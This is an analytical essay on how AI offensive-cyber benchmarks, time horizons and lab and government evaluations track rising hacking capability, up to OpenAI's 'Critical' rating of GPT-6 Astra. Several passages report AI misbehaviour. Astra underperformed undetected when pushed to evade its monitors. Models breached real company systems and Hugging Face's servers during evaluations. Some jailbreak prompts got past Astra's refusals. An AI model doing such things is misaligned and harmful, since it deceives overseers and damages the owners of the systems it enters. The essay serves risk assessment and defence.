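In an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI listed Cybench scores for several models released in 2025, and the scores rose steeply between January and August. DeepSeek R1, from January, scored 16.7%, and an updated version from May scored 35.5%. Claude Opus 4, also from May, scored 46.9%, and GPT-5, from August, scored 73.5%. These scores aren't exactly comparable with those from 2024, because CAISI must have averaged several attempts or used a different number of puzzles. A single attempt at each of the 40 puzzles can only produce a multiple of 2.5%.

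By late 2025, David Slater had given up on public cyber benchmarks. He co-founded Armadin, which uses AI agents to test clients' defences. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater was describing Armadin's own agents, which he said had beaten every public test within four weeks. In CAISI's tests, however, GPT-5 still failed about a quarter of Cybench.

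CyberGym scores are well documented because developers such as Anthropic often report them when they release a model. Its tasks aren't trivial for people. The *CyberGym* paper cites research in which security experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. In 2025, the best agents completed about 20% of the tasks. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, scored 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. In August, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

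Scores on CyberGym roughly quadrupled in about a year and then levelled off, probably because few solvable tasks remained. The models probably kept improving, because scores on harder tests kept rising over the same summer.

OpenAI's best score on ExploitGym rose between May and September 2026, but the size of the increase depends on which exploits count. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 42.4% for that model in September, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The September score is about three times GPT-5.5's official score of 13.4% in May, for which Wang and colleagues counted only exploits of the assigned flaw. The version that OpenAI was running in July counted any captured flag. If OpenAI still scored it that way in September, the score should be compared with the 23.4% of targets on which GPT-5.5 captured a flag in May, which makes the increase about 80%. OpenAI also ran its models without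 a time limit, while Wang and colleagues stopped each run after two hours.

The rise wasn't steady either. Neowin reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber had already reached 39.5% on ExploitGym in June, well above the later GPT-5.6 Sol and close to GPT-6 Astra. Specialised training or easier test conditions may explain its high score. Z.ai's results are even harder to compare. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Z.ai reports 105 and 130 solved tasks for GLM-5.3, under time budgets adjusted for how fast each model produces tokens.

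OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which would require a complete exploit for each of the 41 flaws. When Lee and Brumley published the benchmark, Mythos Preview had managed this for 18 flaws, and GPT-5.5 for none in the standard harness. Both of these earlier models date from April 2026, so the best result rose from less than half of the flaws to all of them in about five months. OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this shouldn't be compared directly with 18 out of 41, because ExploitBench gives partial marks and the percentage may include them. GPT-6 Astra scored only 39% on a version of the benchmark that OpenAI rebuilt from newer flaws.

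AISI has tested models for longest on its own set of narrow tasks, which range from problems for technical people with little security knowledge to ones for specialists with more than ten years' experience. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI allowed it up to 50 million tokens per attempt. That limit may explain part of the rise, but it can't explain most of it, because Mythos Preview also solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens.

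### Time horizons and doubling times

A percentage score depends on which tasks the designers included. For a more meaningful measure, researchers estimate a model's *time horizon*, the time humans need for tasks that the model completes at a set success rate. AISI estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model may need more or less time than that.

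Researchers first time experts on each task, or ask them to estimate how long it would take. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve that falls as the tasks get longer. A common choice is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, and *β* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 1, the model succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the 15-minute ones. Its horizon is therefore 60 minutes if researchers choose a 50% success rate and 15 minutes if they choose 80%.

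To estimate growth, researchers take the most capable model at each date and fit an exponential curve to their horizons:

*H*(*m*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*D*)

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *m* is the number of months since then, and *D* is the *doubling time*. On a logarithmic scale the curve becomes a straight line whose slope gives *D*. If the horizon grew from 16 to 64 minutes in ten months, it would have doubled twice, so *D* would be five months.

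In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% success rates. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

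The research company Lyptus made a separate estimate with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table also includes AISI's calculation from METR's data on general software tasks. The last column converts each doubling time into annual growth.

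| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Up to November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, long period | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, recent period | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR data on software tasks | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

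The three estimates that cover only recent years are fairly close, even though the researchers used different tasks. This is good evidence that horizons have been doubling in months rather than years. The exact doubling time is much less certain and depends strongly on the starting date, as Lyptus's two results show.

AISI's estimate rests on a small number of models, but the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. The data on how long the tasks take people are a greater weakness. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for those.

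These six tasks can no longer show where the strongest models begin to fail. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. If a model completes every task, including the longest, which takes 12 hours, the curve has no drop from which to estimate a horizon, which could be 15 hours or 150. AISI keeps the token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

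Even a precise horizon would describe a model only roughly, because some tasks that humans finish quickly are hard for AI systems, and some that take humans a long time are easy for them. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) argues that the measure is meant to make progress understandable to policymakers rather than to determine how much risk a model poses. That seems right, because a three-hour horizon is easier for a minister to understand than a score of 42% on ExploitGym, and neither figure measures what the model could do against a company that is defending itself.

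### What Irregular found when it tested two models

Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same three suites. Its newest suite, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial and open-source products instead of old versions with planted flaws. The agent receives a goal, such as running code on a system, but no hint about how to reach it. Success may require finding a zero-day, so a model can't just recall a published solution.

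Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rated Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which had also found the most severe of the flaws that Sol discovered. GPT-6 Astra did far better. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol twice because Irregular published new figures for it alongside those for GPT-6 Astra.

| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | GPT-5.6 Sol, second report | GPT-6 Astra |
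|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: network attacks | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 56% | 51% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's averages on single tasks differ by four to six percentage points between its two columns, which gives a rough idea of how much scores change when the model stays the same. GPT-6 Astra's six-point lead on network attacks is therefore weak evidence of progress, but its 32-point lead on CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks with many stages, is much stronger evidence.

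The FrontierCyber results also show why models should be compared on the same version of a test. Between the two reports, Irregular's set grew from 197 to 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra's 38% success rate is nearly four times GPT-5.6 Sol's original 10%, but on the same set of challenges, Astra's rate was about two and a half times Sol's.

Irregular sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges (17%) than on Easy ones (14%). The labels evidently don't match what agents find difficult, so it's risky to infer much from neither model solving an Elite challenge.

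A success on current software doesn't always mean that the agent found the flaw unaided. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol had to run code outside a restricted environment. The software's developers had added a fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began, and the model recognised that the installed version still had the flaw. It completed the challenge about five hours after the fix appeared. Users received the fix four days later. This skill is worrying, but it is closer to exploiting a known flaw than to discovering a new one.

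### Better models, better harnesses and larger budgets

For forecasting, it matters how much of a rise in scores comes from the model, the harness or the budget, because anyone with an existing model can change its harness or give it a larger budget without waiting for a new model.

Token budgets can have a very large effect on scores. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. When the researchers re-ran the tasks it had failed with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, its horizon rose to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. The gain is somewhat exaggerated, because the failed tasks got a second attempt and the successful ones didn't have to be repeated. Even so, a trend line that mixes models with different budgets could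 be badly wrong.

Other limits have similar effects. OpenAI first recorded a score of 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its rebuilt version of ExploitBench, then 11.5% at similar settings when the model hit fewer limits.

Harnesses are harder to hold constant because developers adapt them to new models. For example, OpenAI's Codex tool lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes between context windows (the stretches of text that a model can read at once). According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark unrelated to hacking, and 99% with a different adapter between the model and the test, both as measured by the benchmark's makers. For each model tested on FrontierCyber, Irregular reports the score from the harness that works best. This is sensible for estimating what an attacker could achieve, but a rise in the score may come partly from the harness.

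Several comparisons nevertheless point to real improvement in the models. AISI used the same token limit for all its horizon estimates. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol while producing substantially fewer tokens, so a bigger budget can't explain its lead.

Developers can also make a model much better without building a new one from scratch. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to *post-training*. In post-training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and teach it to carry out tasks, often through trial and reward. Forecasts based on how often companies build new base models could therefore miss some of the growth in capability.

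### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so defenders want to know how soon an open-weight model will match today's best closed ones. Evaluators measure this lag by finding an earlier closed model that scored about the same as an open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The range is wide because the lag depends on the test. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks, but on simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks.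 It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

In October, Lee and Barry (2026) reached a similar result for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. On an index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models seem to be closer in other areas. Raschka (2026) calculated a general lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, although this model was newer than GLM-5.3.

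AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, released in June, at attacking three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that openly available models had become more capable while the gap had stayed roughly the same. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

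A lag in months shows when a capability may spread, but not how large the difference between the models is. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the leading model's horizon is about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as that of a model six to seven months behind. The difference can look much greater on a particular test. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in the joint British and American assessment in July, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. Yet Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the same model strong on single tasks.

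Open-weight models can partly make up for weaker ability with lower prices. AISI estimates that one full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek's model could sometimes succeed, and on AISI's network it didn't get as far on average as Anthropic's.

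Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit what the model could do. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The change doubled the model's failure rate, but it still scored far above its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33%.

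This suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from general skill at programming and working through long tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Kimi K3 may already have learned from similar material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Removing the data also offers limited protection after release, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further on hacking tasks.

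### Saturation and replacement

A benchmark is *saturated* when the strongest models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. The clearest case is ExploitBench, where GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. A stronger model could only match that score, even if it worked ten times faster or could exploit much harder flaws.

A benchmark can saturate well below 100% if some tasks are impossible or the grader rejects correct solutions. CyberGym may already have saturated at around 85%. Scores on ExploitGym have more room to rise. OpenAI's models had captured the flag in 700 of its 898 tasks at least once by July, so a model could in principle reach at least 78% if any captured flag counts. Testers could keep ExploitGym useful for longer by leaving the defences on, since Mythos Preview solved only 5% of the tasks with them on in May.

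Benchmarks are also becoming too easy for models more quickly. Cybench appeared in 2024, and scores on it could still rise a year later, while models took about five months to go from partial success on ExploitBench to a perfect score. AISI also spent about five months building its Zero Energy network. If that pace continues, a test that is hard for current models when a team starts building it could be too easy by the time it is ready.

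Designers have responded by using newer flaws, larger networks and stronger defences, or by dropping planted flaws altogether as FrontierCyber does. However, each new test starts without earlier scores for comparison. Testers can partly fix this by running older models on it, as Irregular did with GPT-5.6 Sol on the larger version of FrontierCyber.

Tests on current software need this kind of re-run most, because their targets keep changing. Irregular reports the zero-days that agents find, so the software's makers can fix them. The next model may then be tested on a product without the flaw that the previous model exploited, and its score could fall even if it is more capable. Irregular can avoid this by keeping the original version of each product, but that version gradually becomes old software with known flaws, the kind of target FrontierCyber was meant to replace.

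## How well the scores predict real attacks, and the decisions that rest on them

Developers and governments use these scores to decide who may have access to a model and what safeguards it needs. Those decisions can be wrong if a score poorly predicts what the model could do to a real organisation. Some features of the tests make models look more dangerous than they are, and others leave some of their abilities undetected.

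### Flaws the model may remember

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the model's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one run, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw in V8 but couldn't build a working exploit. It then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to run its own code. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that the model exploited all 41 of the flaws it was assigned. This run is good evidence that the benchmark needs to check which flaw an agent used, although Lee and Brumley had argued that their design made such a check unnecessary.

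OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark using flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%. OpenAI also changed several other conditions, so the drop may not be due to contamination alone.

| | Public ExploitBench | OpenAI's rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 in V8 | 20 high-severity ones in V8 |
| When they became public | Early enough to be in the training data | June to August 2026 |
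| Target | The V8 engine on its own | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
| What earns credit | Partial marks, combined over five attempts | Running code |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |

OpenAI also says some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so nobody knows the highest possible score. OpenAI would also need to test older flaws under the new rules to isolate the effect of contamination.

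If memory explained most of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, that lead should have shrunk on the new flaws. Instead, Astra scored more than three times Sol's better result. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it can't have memorised.

Two other test sets support this. SRE-Bench uses 262 compiled files made from 19 privately written programs, and the agent has to work out how they function without seeing the source code. Astra solved 88% of the tasks in one attempt and Sol solved 55.9%. Sandbox Bench is an internal OpenAI set of 22 challenges, and all but one of its vulnerabilities are zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets and Sol broke one. SRE-Bench doesn't test exploitation, and Sandbox Bench is small, but the answers to either are unlikely to have been in a model's training data. Contamination probably inflates scores on public benchmarks without explaining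 much of the recent progress.

According to the system card, OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks and had a judging agent confirm that each exploit used the intended flaw. The fairest comparison for Astra's 42.4% is therefore GPT-5.5's official 13.4% in May, although OpenAI allowed Astra more time.

### Hints, missing defenders and disabled safeguards

An agent in ExploitBench or ExploitGym starts from a known flaw, with help such as the patch or an input that triggers the flaw. Someone looking for a new vulnerability has no such help, so neither score measures how well a model would find one.

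The hints are more realistic for attacks on computers that nobody has updated, because attackers can read the patch too. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is also worried about neglected weaknesses. He thinks the danger comes from vulnerabilities that people have tolerated for too long, which attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

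The lack of defenders is a harder objection to dismiss. Even Zero Energy had no security team, and Irregular found that Astra was much better than Sol at breaking in but that the two were almost equal at staying hidden. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the NCSC thinks attacks by the latest models would probably be detectable.

Detecting an attack helps only if someone responds in time. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents only after they had run code on its servers, and some of the companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered did not notice. A test without defenders probably overstates the danger to a company with a good security team much more than the danger to a small firm without one.

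The scores also come from models with their safeguards disabled, so they don't measure what the public can do with a model, as AISI acknowledges in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI launched refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that when it tried to trick Astra into complying, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through. OpenAI wrote those prompts to be difficult, and its products have further filters, but an attacker can try many times.

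The NCSC expects open-weight models, which have no company filters, to reach cyber capability comparable to the Astra models' during 2027. A score obtained with safeguards disabled is therefore a reasonable indication of what attackers may soon have, even though it describes today's public product poorly.

### What a test can fail to bring out

OpenAI's most demanding tests of Astra were very different from a normal benchmark run. The company's experts gave the model web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 *subagents* (additional agents that work on parts of a problem). Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a browser, so the run would have counted as a failure under ExploitGym's original two-hour limit.

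Turn limits can have the same effect. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on the rebuilt ExploitBench to a 300-turn limit that its customers don't face.

Most benchmarks also run one agent at a time. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so an agent's score when working alone may be a poor predictor of what a large group could do. But that attack was an accident with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered. OpenAI would have to repeat Astra's test with a single agent to find out how much the subagents contributed to its result.

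The tests also leave out human help. OpenAI notes that in most vulnerability research with AI today, a person points the agent towards promising parts of a program and stops it from following dead ends. OpenAI did not let the experts supervising Astra do this, because it wanted to know what the model could do unaided. That was the right test for a threshold about autonomous attacks, but a skilled attacker working with the model might achieve more than the model did alone.

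Refusals make it harder to compare different companies' models, and they can continue even after a company turns off its filters. OpenAI's published comparison lists ExploitGym scores for Claude Fable, but according to a footnote, they come from Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Scores from the more restricted version might have reflected refusals as much as skill.

A faulty grader can also lower scores. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether agents can discover flaws in JavaScript engines, could not trace flaws to their source accurately enough, which limited how high scores could go. OpenAI reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer and added an agent to examine how each solution worked.

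Sandbagging, in which a model suspects a test and deliberately does badly, is the hardest problem to rule out. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without the monitors noticing. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to underperform undetected, so it doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in its cyber tests, but it does make a low score less reassuring. A high score is less affected, because a working exploit shows that the model can write one.

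### What the models found in current software

Tests on up-to-date products avoid several of these problems, because the products contain no planted flaw and the tests have no published solution. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser and the kernel of a widely used operating system. They gave it source code and standard research tools but no hint about where to look.

Astra found several zero-days in the browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that the version they had tested lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also turned an ordinary account on the operating system into one with full control in less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers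 and did not name the products.

Irregular's tests also turned up serious flaws in current products. Astra found a zero-day in the latest release of a widely used open-source database and exploited it to run code on the server. On a modern phone, it found a flaw that lets an app change or delete text messages when it only has permission to read them. It found this flaw by reverse engineering parts of the phone's software, so keeping source code private isn't always much protection.

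In a third result, Astra exploited the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but this result needs more caution because Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need another flaw to escape that sandbox.

Irregular concluded that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. However, Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's could search the web and use dozens of subagents. The two groups may also have meant different things by "hardened", and outsiders can't compare the targets while OpenAI keeps their details secret.

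Both accounts could be right if Astra, given enough time and computing power, can break into some well-protected products but not others. OpenAI's two examples show that such attacks are possible, but measuring how often the model would succeed against a new target would require testing it on more products and counting the failures.

### Why attacks have not risen with the scores

In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. Part of that change had come by November, when Horne said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month and that major technology companies were repairing hundreds in a single update.

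Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that nobody had yet observed an increase in attacks comparable to the record number of patches. Exploitation had still not shown such an increase in early November, although Horne expected an unprecedented rise in incidents in the following months.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools. This fits the assessment in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

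No increase in attacks had appeared by the autumn of 2026, though one probably should have if high scores led directly to more attacks. There are several possible reasons. The strongest models had filters, and open-weight models were months behind. Some victims may not have noticed attacks yet. Criminals who can already get in with stolen passwords also have little reason to pay for new exploits. If the filters and the lag of open models are the main reasons, attacks should increase once comparable open models arrive, but the increase may be much smaller if attackers mostly don't need better exploits.

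Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI-enabled attacks to grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. A company that lets an agent change its systems risks breaking them, whereas an attacker has much less to lose from a mistake.

Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during evaluations in the summer of 2026, and these breaches give more direct evidence of what models do to such systems. According to Martin, in most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Benchmarks of exploit writing don't test these methods. Claude Opus 4.7 scored under 1% on ExploitGym in May, yet it reached a real company's database, so a low score on that benchmark is weak evidence that a model is safe to connect to the internet.

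OpenAI's agents, by contrast, used previously unknown flaws to get past working controls, so advanced exploitation also succeeded outside a benchmark. But the breaches can't replace a test, because they don't provide a success rate or a fair way to compare models. They happened under unusual conditions, and the published accounts focus on the runs in which an agent got in.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

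OpenAI makes release decisions under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework defines levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at each level. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

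The Critical level is about stronger defences and less human help. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened systems of critical importance, without a person's help.
- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets when it receives only a general goal.

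OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. It had assessed the High level with CVE-Bench and its own capture-the-flag challenges, but has since retired both as saturated. Their scores could still show that a model had reached High, but not how far past that level it was.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's activity as an agent. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Acting before it was sure made sense because early tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and waiting for proof would have left a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls.

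OpenAI cited the perfect score on ExploitBench, the results on newer flaws and the experts' tests on the browser and operating system. ExploitBench alone couldn't have settled the matter, because it uses known flaws and both conditions require a model to do something new. The expert tests are the strongest evidence, since Astra found unknown flaws in hardened products and exploited them unaided.

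The weak point is the word "many" in the first condition. OpenAI described full attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular's findings and the Sandbox Bench results add more targets, but some were less well protected. A strict reader of the definition could argue that OpenAI had not yet shown enough successes. The rating still seems right, because a premature rating would have caused some delay and frustrated some users, whereas a late one could have given attackers access to a model without adequate safeguards.

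Constantin reports that AISI later said its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The results are mainly evidence about the second condition, because the agents received a general goal and had to find their own way through the network. They are weaker evidence about a fully hardened target because of the unintended foothold and the missing updates.

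OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the model's Critical rating. The framework required the company to guard against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

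Once a model has crossed the threshold, the decision to release it depends mostly on how well the safeguards work, and outsiders can check less of the evidence for that. OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient after a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group, which relied on a confidential report. The company published a summary and withheld details that could help attackers. The risk of helping attackers justifies some secrecy, but OpenAI still sets the threshold, judges the evidence and decides whether to release its own product.

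### The classified American benchmark

The US government's own threshold comes from the classified benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency responsible for electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

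Developers can ask the government to assess a model they are still building. If the model is covered, they can then give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That release may itself come before the public launch. The order prohibits using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models.

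Thirty days should be long enough for a demanding test. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, so testers could fit in about 17 runs one after another, and more if they ran several copies of the network in parallel. They would have less time if the model could already solve the existing ranges and they had to build a new one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might miss a risk. When the service published it on 9 July, the government had not yet defined the threshold, which was due by 1 August. In August the White House said it had settled the tests but did not immediately explain what they would measure. The order tells agencies to share assessments with developers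 and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't require them to publish the threshold.

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Public tasks end up in training data, and a company that knows the tasks could train its model to score below the threshold. A realistic test might also contain flaws that still affect people's computers, or reveal methods the NSA itself uses.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Auditors found a faulty check in CVE-Bench, and a similar error in a classified benchmark could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Outside researchers couldn't detect it, and the public couldn't tell whether officials had applied the same standard to every company.

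The scheme is voluntary, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that might face such an order has a strong reason to want to know how the government measures danger.

The government could keep the tasks classified and still publish the general wording of the threshold, the kinds of task, the time and token limits, and the margin of error. AISI did something similar when it described the design and weaknesses of the network in Zero Energy. Without at least this information, Congress will find it hard to judge whether the tests work or should become compulsory.

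### The NCSC's advice to organisations

Most organisations have no say in which models AI companies release, so they can only prepare for the attacks that might follow. On 1 December, the day AISI published its results on Zero Energy, the NCSC responded with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Haigh told organisations to reassess their risks and said that any analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

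KBY Technologies reports that the agency thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It was most concerned about networks that don't meet the government's basic security standards. It did not treat the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. This reading is reasonable because the agents beat a carefully designed network, but started inside it and faced no security team.

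The NCSC's first priority is for organisations to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet. It wants them to install updates on the remaining systems within hours instead of days, watch those systems continuously for signs of a break-in, and take old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. It also recommends tested backups, practice in responding to an attack, and passkeys, which replace passwords with a login tied to a device.

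Little of this advice is new, as the agency admits, and most of it would be worth following even if the benchmarks overstated the danger. Using passkeys and exposing fewer systems would also help against the basic methods that models used in the 2026 breaches. Updating every system within hours is harder to justify, because a hurried update can stop a hospital or factory from working. Hospitals and factories may do better to take the system off the internet first, then test the update before installing it.
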